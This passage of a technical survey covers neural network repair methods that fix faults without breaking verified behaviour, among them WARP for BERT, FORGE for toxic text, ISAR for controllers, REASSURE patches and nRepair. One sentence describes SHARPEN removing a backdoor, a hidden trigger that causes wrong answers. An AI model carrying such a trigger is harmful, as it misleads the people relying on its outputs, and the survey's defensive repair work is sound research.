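If only the output layer changes, the solver can also protect a property over its whole input set, even if that property has never failed. For example, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the output layer that makes a network fair to all inputs similar to a given one. It first computes an interval that contains each hidden value for all of these inputs, and then constrains the output over the intervals.

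These constraints can be linear. Suppose a property requires w·h + b ≥ 0, where each hidden value hⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The product wⱼhⱼ is smallest at one end of the interval, so it is enough to find numbers Pⱼ with

Pⱼ ≤ wⱼlⱼ, Pⱼ ≤ wⱼuⱼ and b + Σⱼ Pⱼ ≥ 0

In the earlier case, B requires f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 1 to 1.5. The constraints now cover both ends of this interval, and the smallest repair is (2, −3), with f(1) = −1, f(1.5) = 0 and f(2) = 1. Both properties hold everywhere.

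A repair loop could add constraints of this kind for every verified property before any of them fails. The earlier layers stay the same, so the loop needs to compute the intervals only once. However, the intervals allow combinations of hidden values that no real input produces, so the solver may find no solution even when a good repair exists. Splitting the input set into smaller parts gives tighter intervals but more constraints.

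Changing several layers and covering a whole input set at the same time is much harder. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, use a logic solver to find weights that satisfy a property at every input. Their method only handles networks with up to a few hundred weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a property hold. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and probably much harder problems. Cohen and Stricman state that repair is among the hardest problems in this class, but the 2026 paper only conjectures it.

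### Recent results on language models

Two papers from 2026 apply quadratic programs to transformers, the type of network used in language models. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs BERT and DistilBERT, two older models that classify text, by changing a layer of 768 × 768 weights just before the output layer. The outputs aren't linear in these weights, so WARP uses gradients to make a linear approximation of the outputs, solves the quadratic program, and repeats with new gradients until every repair holds. This resembles gradient projection with margins, but each step is larger and the loop ends with a test on the real network.

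WARP sets hard constraints on protected samples but allows the constraints on new repairs to be violated with a penalty. If the two conflict, the new repair fails first, which is a sensible rule for preventing regressions.

In the larger tests, WARP fixed all 105 to 108 misclassified film reviews and kept all 800 protected samples correct, in 33 seconds for DistilBERT and 77 seconds for BERT. Protected samples had a required margin of 0.3, which 2 of the 800 narrowly missed on DistilBERT and 14 on BERT. They were still correct because the margin was larger than the approximation error. Without a margin, some might have regressed.

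Without protected samples, accuracy on other ordinary reviews fell to about 1%. The task has only two possible answers, so the repair had reversed the model's answers on almost all of these reviews. Accuracy was a little over 50% with 50 protected samples, 91 to 93% with 800, and about 96% with 2,400. Before the repair, Hsu and colleagues briefly fine-tune the last layers to make the program easier to solve. They choose the protected samples from those the fine-tuned model gets right, so the perfect score on the protected samples excludes any that fine-tuning broke.

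The same group extended the method to models that generate text. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, reduce toxic output in five models with up to about 3 billion weights. When a generated text becomes toxic, FORGE finds the token (a word or part of a word) most responsible and looks for a harmless alternative. It then changes the output layer so that the alternative scores at least 0.1 higher than the toxic candidates. The scores are linear in these weights, so the solution is exact for the given preceding text. (GPT-2 and some other models use the same weights to read their input. FORGE's argument requires separating the two first, since otherwise the repair also changes the values that enter the output layer.)

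Each new problem also includes constraints from all the texts repaired so far and from 50 neutral prompts. The solver never found a conflict, but the test was mild. On GPT-2, only nine of 42 prompts needed repair, and repairing them took 17 solves. Bias on separate prompts fell by 70 to 88% across the five models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6 to 20%.

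A second version of FORGE has no explicit constraints. It changes middle layers, and projects each change so that it barely affects those layers' outputs for typical inputs. If k is such an input and ΔW is the change to a layer's weights, the aim is ΔW·k = 0. For one layer with unchanged inputs, this works for steps of any size, unlike ordinary gradient projection. This version reduced bias more than the first on GPT-2 and both Llama models, and less on both Qwen models. Perplexity rose less on all five, but this version gives no guarantee for any particular repair.

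An old fault can return in FORGE even with exact solutions. At each earlier position in the same text, the constraint compares the chosen token only with its closest competitor, so a token that used to rank third could overtake both. The constraints also assume that the preceding text stays the same, but a later repair may change an early word. After each repair, FORGE regenerates the current text and undoes the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02. With up to 15 repairs per text, toxicity could still rise by as much as 0.3 in total. A loop that must not regress should also regenerate the texts from all earlier repairs, which takes little time with only a few dozen prompts.

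## Limiting what an update may change

Constraints protect the inputs and properties on a list. A repair loop can also restrict the update as a whole. It can test each new network and discard it if a check that used to pass now fails, or it can build the update so that it affects only a small part of the input space.

### Rejecting updates that break something

A loop that rejects bad updates keeps a copy of the last accepted weights. After each retraining, it rechecks everything that passed before and restores the copy if anything now fails, so accepted networks never lose anything the checks cover. The loop may still fail to make progress, because rejecting an update doesn't produce a better one.

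In the earlier two-weight network, where A requires f(2) ≥ 1 and B requires f(1) ≤ 0, the smallest repair of A breaks B, so the loop returns the weights to (0, 0). Retraining produces the same repair again. A smaller step doesn't help, since any step in this direction raises f(1) above zero.

Trying random directions helps, but slowly. The two gradients are about 162 degrees apart, so only about 18 of the 360 degrees, or one in 20, contain directions that improve A without harming B. With more weights and more protected properties, useful directions can be much rarer.

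### Repair with Preservation

Lu and colleagues apply this idea to neural controllers, whose requirements concern whole trajectories. In their *Repair with Preservation* problem, the new controller must succeed from every starting state where the old one did, and should succeed from as many others as possible. The old controller meets the first condition, so the problem always has a solution, though it may be no better than the old controller.

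To make the problem manageable, they divide the starting states into small regions. They run Verisig, a sound but incomplete verifier, on each region and simulate 100 random starting states from it. This sorts the regions into three groups:

- *Protected* regions are those that the verifier proved.
- *Failing* regions contain at least one sampled state from which the controller fails.
- *Undecided* regions have no proof and no known failure. The method neither protects nor repairs them.

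The robustness score of a trajectory works like a satisfaction value, so it is negative when the controller fails. The algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), uses it as follows:

1. It picks the failing region with the highest average score, which is probably the easiest to repair.
2. It adds a little random noise to every weight and simulates the region's failing samples and all the protected samples.
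3. It accepts the new weights only if they pass a test of overall quality and every protected sample still succeeds. Otherwise it keeps the old ones. It tries 100 such changes in a row.
4. It simulates the samples from all the failing regions again. Any region whose 100 samples now all succeed joins the protected group, although the verifier hasn't proved it.
5. It returns to step 1 until no failing regions remain or progress stalls. Then the verifier checks every region.

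The quality test in step 3 uses an *energy*, which ISAR tries to maximise:

E(θ) = average score of the failing samples + λ · average of log(score) over the protected samples

The second term is a *log barrier*. The logarithm drops more steeply as a score approaches zero, so the barrier discourages changes that use up a protected sample's margin. The logarithm of a negative score is undefined, so the method substitutes a low value such as −1,000.

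The barrier alone would be weak protection. One of the test systems starts with 141 protected regions, which contain 14,100 protected samples. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, breaking one sample lowers the energy by only about 0.07. A slightly larger gain in the failing region would outweigh that, so ISAR also needs the rule that every protected sample must succeed.

ISAR sometimes accepts a change that lowers the energy, because this can help the search escape a local optimum. The printed probability of doing so is exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the change in energy and τ is a temperature parameter that falls during the search. This formula looks like it has a sign error, because a worse candidate has a negative Δ and therefore gets a value above 1 (for example, 1.65 for Δ = −0.5 and τ = 1). The correct formula for a maximised energy is exp(Δ/τ), which gives 0.61. A program that followed the printed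 version would probably accept every worse candidate that passed the protection rule, which would make the search less efficient but leave the protected samples just as safe.

### Results on two control problems

The underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. In the mountain-car problem, an underpowered car must reach a hilltop within 110 seconds, and it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain enough speed. Both controllers are small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each for the vehicle and 16 units each for the car.

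Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with two variants. One follows the energy gradient instead of making random changes, and the other leaves out both the barrier and the protection rule. The times exclude verification.

| System | Method | Protected regions that lost their proof | Failing regions repaired | Repair time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater vehicle | Gradient steps | 0 of 141 | 0 of 896 | – |
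| Underwater vehicle | No protection | 9 of 141 | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 27 s |
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR | 0 of 141 | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 1,560 s |
| Mountain car | Gradient steps | 0 of 366 | 0 of 523 | – |
| Mountain car | No protection | 29 of 366 | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 15 s |
| Mountain car | ISAR | 0 of 366 | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 360 s |

(The abstract of the 2025 paper names the mountain car first, which makes it look as if the 81.4% belonged to the car.)

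The gradient variant got stuck in the same way as the two-weight example. At all three step sizes, every update broke at least one protected sample. ISAR broke no protected region on either system. It repaired no fewer regions than the unprotected search on the vehicle, but 66 fewer on the mountain car.

A region counts as "repaired" if all 100 samples succeed, even without a proof. On the vehicle, the number of proved regions rose from 141 to 173, so the verifier proved at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions. It proved a larger share of the mountain-car repairs, at least 92 of 123.

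On the vehicle, the unprotected search left 166 failing regions, which is exactly 896 minus 730, so the nine protected regions lost their proofs without any sampled failure. On the mountain car, 29 regions with no previously known failure now had one. At most 11 of these could have been undecided regions, so at least 18 protected regions actually regressed.

ISAR also seems to have caused some regressions outside the protected group. It left 410 failing mountain-car regions, ten more than the 400 expected from 523 minus 123. All the protected regions kept their proofs, so the extra ten must come from the 11 undecided regions, unless one of the published counts is wrong. A loop can avoid such regressions by also protecting the samples from undecided regions.

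In 2025 Lu and colleagues added comparisons with existing repair methods, none of which has a protection step. STLGym, which uses the robustness score as a reward for reinforcement learning, repaired 23.9% of the failing mountain-car regions with its best learning algorithm, about as many as ISAR, but 89.1% of the protected regions (326 of 366) lost their proofs. On the vehicle, two other learning algorithms repaired 81.3% and 69.5% of the failing regions. They broke protected regions in the corner farthest from the failures, presumably because all the new training data came from failing states.

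Two further methods imitate a planner that computes good actions by optimisation. One changes only the last layer, and the other changes every layer but is meant to keep the weights close to their original values. On the mountain car, they broke 89.1% and 91.3% of the protected regions, respectively. This test was hard for them because the planner succeeded from only two of 8,173 failing states and so produced just 220 training examples. On the vehicle, with 14,130 examples, neither method broke any protected region, but both repaired fewer regions than ISAR.

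Overriding the network's actions without changing the network can also cause regressions. A "shield" that takes over when it predicts a failure turned 4.9% of the successful starting states into failures on the vehicle and 41.8% on the mountain car. The mountain car figure is doubtful because it is based on 827 successful states out of 9,000, when the regions without a known failure should have supplied at least 3,770.

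### What sampling protects and what it costs

During the repair, ISAR checks only samples. If the controller fails on 1% of a region, 100 random samples have a 37% chance of missing every failure. ISAR also reuses the same samples throughout, so the weights can overfit them.

The final verification can fail on a protected region, but the algorithm has no step for restoring the lost proof. Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or a larger λ if this happens, which it didn't in their tests. A safer loop would verify the protected regions after every pass through the five steps and return to the last controller for which all the proofs held. Verification took an average of 360 seconds per region for the vehicle and 1,975 seconds for the mountain car. On the 40 processors Lu and colleagues used, each check of the initially protected regions would take about 21 minutes for the vehicle and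 five hours for the mountain car.

Protection also slowed the search by a factor of 58 on the vehicle and 24 on the car, because testing each change means simulating every protected sample. The worst-case time grows with the square of the number of regions, so halving their width in both dimensions gives four times as many regions and can take 16 times as long. Random changes to all the weights will probably work less well in larger networks, where a smaller share of such changes is useful.

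The search doesn't need to be random for "two-level lattice" networks, a special type of network. In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry show that, under certain conditions, repair with preservation becomes two largely separate convex problems for these networks, one mostly local and the other mostly global.

### Why small weight changes aren't enough

A retraining loop can try to limit an update's effects in advance instead of testing for them afterwards. Two obvious methods, changing only a few weights and changing weights very little, do not limit which inputs the update affects.

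In the two-weight network, repairing A by changing only b requires b = 1, which makes B fail by 1. Changing only w requires w = 0.5, which makes B fail by 0.5. Repairing A while keeping B intact requires a larger change involving both weights, to (1, −1).

As with the reuse of old proofs, a change to the last layer that is harmless to a property with a large margin can break one with a small margin. A limit on the weight change therefore protects a property only if the limit is small enough for that property's margin.

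Several repair tools look for the few units most responsible for a fault. CARE, from *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), sets each hidden unit to different values and measures how much the unwanted output changes. It then searches for new weights for the 10% of units with the largest effect. A repair succeeds if the share of violations on a set of inputs falls below a threshold and accuracy doesn't drop too far.

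The paper defines the distance between two networks as the probability that their predictions differ, but measures the difference in their accuracy, which can hide many negative flips. CARE also left several other properties violated in the ACAS Xu tests by Yang, Chi and colleagues.

SHARPEN, a more recent tool presented by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, has the same weakness. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the units that contribute to it. To repair a backdoor (a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers), SHARPEN compares these values in the faulty network and a clean one, then adjusts the units that differ most. In a repair loop, the last network that satisfied the property could perhaps serve as the clean one. To preserve behaviour, SHARPEN requires that average accuracy fall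 by no more than a set amount, and the reported drop is typically below two percentage points. On 10,000 test images, a two-point drop means that the network misclassifies at least 200 images it used to classify correctly.

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) repaired a HorizontalCAS network that should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They then checked 79 linear pieces of the input space where the network had correctly advised "strong left" for intruders from the right. PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact repair method, changed only one layer. The correct advice was lost on 4% of these pieces when PRDNN repaired ten faulty ones, on 8% when it repaired 20 or 50, and on none when it repaired all 87.

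Their digit-recognition tests allow a similar estimate. The original network classified 98.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly. After PRDNN repaired 100 of the misclassified images, accuracy would have been 99.0% if nothing else had changed. It was 96.1%, so the repair must have caused errors on at least 290 or so images that the network had classified correctly. Fine-tuning on 50 misclassified images reduced accuracy to 67.0%, so it must have caused at least 3,150 such errors.

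### Patches for one linear piece

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, directly limits the change in the output. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that is active only near the fault. Like PRDNN, it uses the network's linear pieces. It finds the piece that contains the counterexample and repairs the network across that whole piece.

One of their examples is the network

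f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output must lie between 0 and 2. Only the piece where both units are on is faulty. The output there is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). REASSURE uses a linear program to find a linear correction p(x) that brings the whole piece into the allowed range and whose largest value is as small as possible.

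The paper gives the correction as −½x₁ − ½x₂, but this creates a new violation by lowering the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. The correction p(x) = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ works, giving outputs of 2, 2, 0.75 and 0 at the piece's four corners, all within the allowed range.

The correction must also switch off outside the piece. REASSURE builds a second function g(x) from max(0, …) units. It equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 once any of the inequalities that define the piece fails by 1/γ, where γ is a number that the user chooses. The patch is

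h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as p can ever be, positive or negative. On the piece, g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output stays exactly the same. In between, the patch fades out, so the output never jumps. Fu and Li prove that, for large enough γ, the patch has no effect on pieces that don't touch the repaired one and doesn't make a correct neighbouring piece incorrect.

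The tests support this. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty pieces of the HorizontalCAS network in 2.5 seconds and broke none of the 79 correct ones. On the digit classifier, repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 test images raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The repaired images alone account for these gains, so the patches had almost no other net effect. They also did little to correct similar images that the network got wrong.

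### Adding more patches

Later patches can disturb earlier ones if a loop simply adds them up. Suppose two faulty pieces share an edge where the output is 3 and the allowed range is 0 to 2. Each piece gets a correction of −2, which alone would bring the output to 1. But both patches are active on the edge, so together they bring it to −1, below the allowed range.

REASSURE avoids this by applying the first correction p₁ to both pieces and then adding p₂ − p₁ on the second piece only. The total correction at the edge is then −2. Fu and Li prove that, with this construction, a patch for a new piece can't make an earlier repaired piece incorrect. Adding a separate patch to the repaired network isn't safe when pieces touch, so a loop has to rebuild the combined patch in each round.

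The proof covers only the property that the patches are meant to repair. If another property applies to the same inputs, the correction may break it, so its conditions belong in the same linear program.

The patches also make the network larger. The original HorizontalCAS network has about 3,000 parameters, and each patch added 66 on average. All 87 patches would add about 5,700, nearly twice the original number. PRDNN doubles the network's size however many repairs it makes, so it adds fewer parameters than patching once there are more than about 45 patches.

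A patch gets larger as the number of inputs grows. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and 512 hidden units, so describing one piece could take up to about 400,000 numbers before removing redundant inequalities, compared with about 269,000 weights in the whole network.

For large networks, REASSURE can start the patch at a later layer, where the pieces have simpler descriptions. The change is then confined to inputs that produce similar internal values, rather than to nearby inputs, and it can affect more ordinary inputs. After 50 repairs to a version of the image classifier AlexNet, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% with REASSURE and to 68.9% with PRDNN.

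### Modified copies for parts of the input set

nRepair also leaves the original network in place, but it sends some inputs to modified copies. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, start by running a verifier on the property's whole input set. If the proof fails, nRepair cuts the set in half and tries each half separately, and so on. Parts that the verifier can prove keep the original network.

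When a part is too small to split further, nRepair finds a counterexample in it and picks the hidden unit that most affects the violation. It sets that unit's output to a new constant, and repeats this with the same or other units until the verifier proves the property for that part. At run time, a gate sends each input in a repaired part to the copy of the network repaired for that part, and sends all other inputs to the original network.

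Across 587 repair tasks, nRepair succeeded on 98.5% of the tasks for ACAS Xu, 94.8% for digits and 96.7% for CIFAR-10 photographs. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs, but their scores changed a lot in the comparison with SpecRepair.

For a single property, a later repair can't disturb an earlier one, because the parts of the input space don't overlap and each has its own copy. With several properties, the parts can overlap. In the published procedure, the gate uses the first copy in its list whose part contains the input. If that copy satisfies only one of two properties that apply there, the other can fail. Giving the overlap one copy that the verifier has checked against both properties fixes this.

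A copy takes little memory, since nRepair needs to store only the boundaries of its part and the units with constant outputs. The number of parts is a bigger concern. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs three times gives 32,768 parts, and the gate may have to search through all the repaired parts each time the network runs. The output can also jump where two parts meet, which may rule out nRepair for robot control, as it ruled out PRDNN.

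### Local changes in a control loop

An update that changes a controller's behaviour in only some states can still affect which states the system reaches later. If a car's controller brakes earlier in one state, the car reaches different states afterwards, and the controller may handle those badly even though its behaviour there hasn't changed.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) addresses this for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one action in each. Its tool, ReachECO, computes step by step which states the system can reach. If one of them is unsafe, ReachECO looks for a different action in the step before it. If that is too late, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake in time, ReachECO moves back another step.

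Each search produces a constraint that lists all safe continuations it found. A solver then chooses one action per cell to satisfy the constraints from every round, while trying to stay close to the original controller. If the constraints conflict, the tool looks for an earlier point to intervene. It may drop some old constraints, but it rechecks the reachable states from the first step the repair affects. Any controller it returns therefore has a proof that covers all starting states, either for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely.

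Kresse and colleagues compared several methods on a car that must not hit the vehicle in front. All the methods in the table had access to the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The last column shows how much of the controller's behaviour changed.

| Method | Proved safe | Behaviour changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReachECO | yes | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | yes | 96.9% |
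| Fine-tuning an ordinary neural network | yes | 47.8% |
| REASSURE patches on an ordinary neural network | no proof | 1.2% |

Changes on this scale put at risk any behaviour that the specification doesn't cover, although a changed action isn't necessarily worse and both kinds of fine-tuned controller passed verification. REASSURE changed the least, partly because its network was safer to begin with. Its patches added 2,350 parameters, and the verifier couldn't handle the patched network's structure. A repair loop that adds patches therefore needs a verifier that can still check the result.

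ReachECO uses most of its computation to search through future actions. When the starting states covered a larger range of distances, it had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and trying 11 possible actions at each step became infeasible. It could still repair the controller by considering only full braking as an alternative. That repair took about 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of the controller's behaviour.
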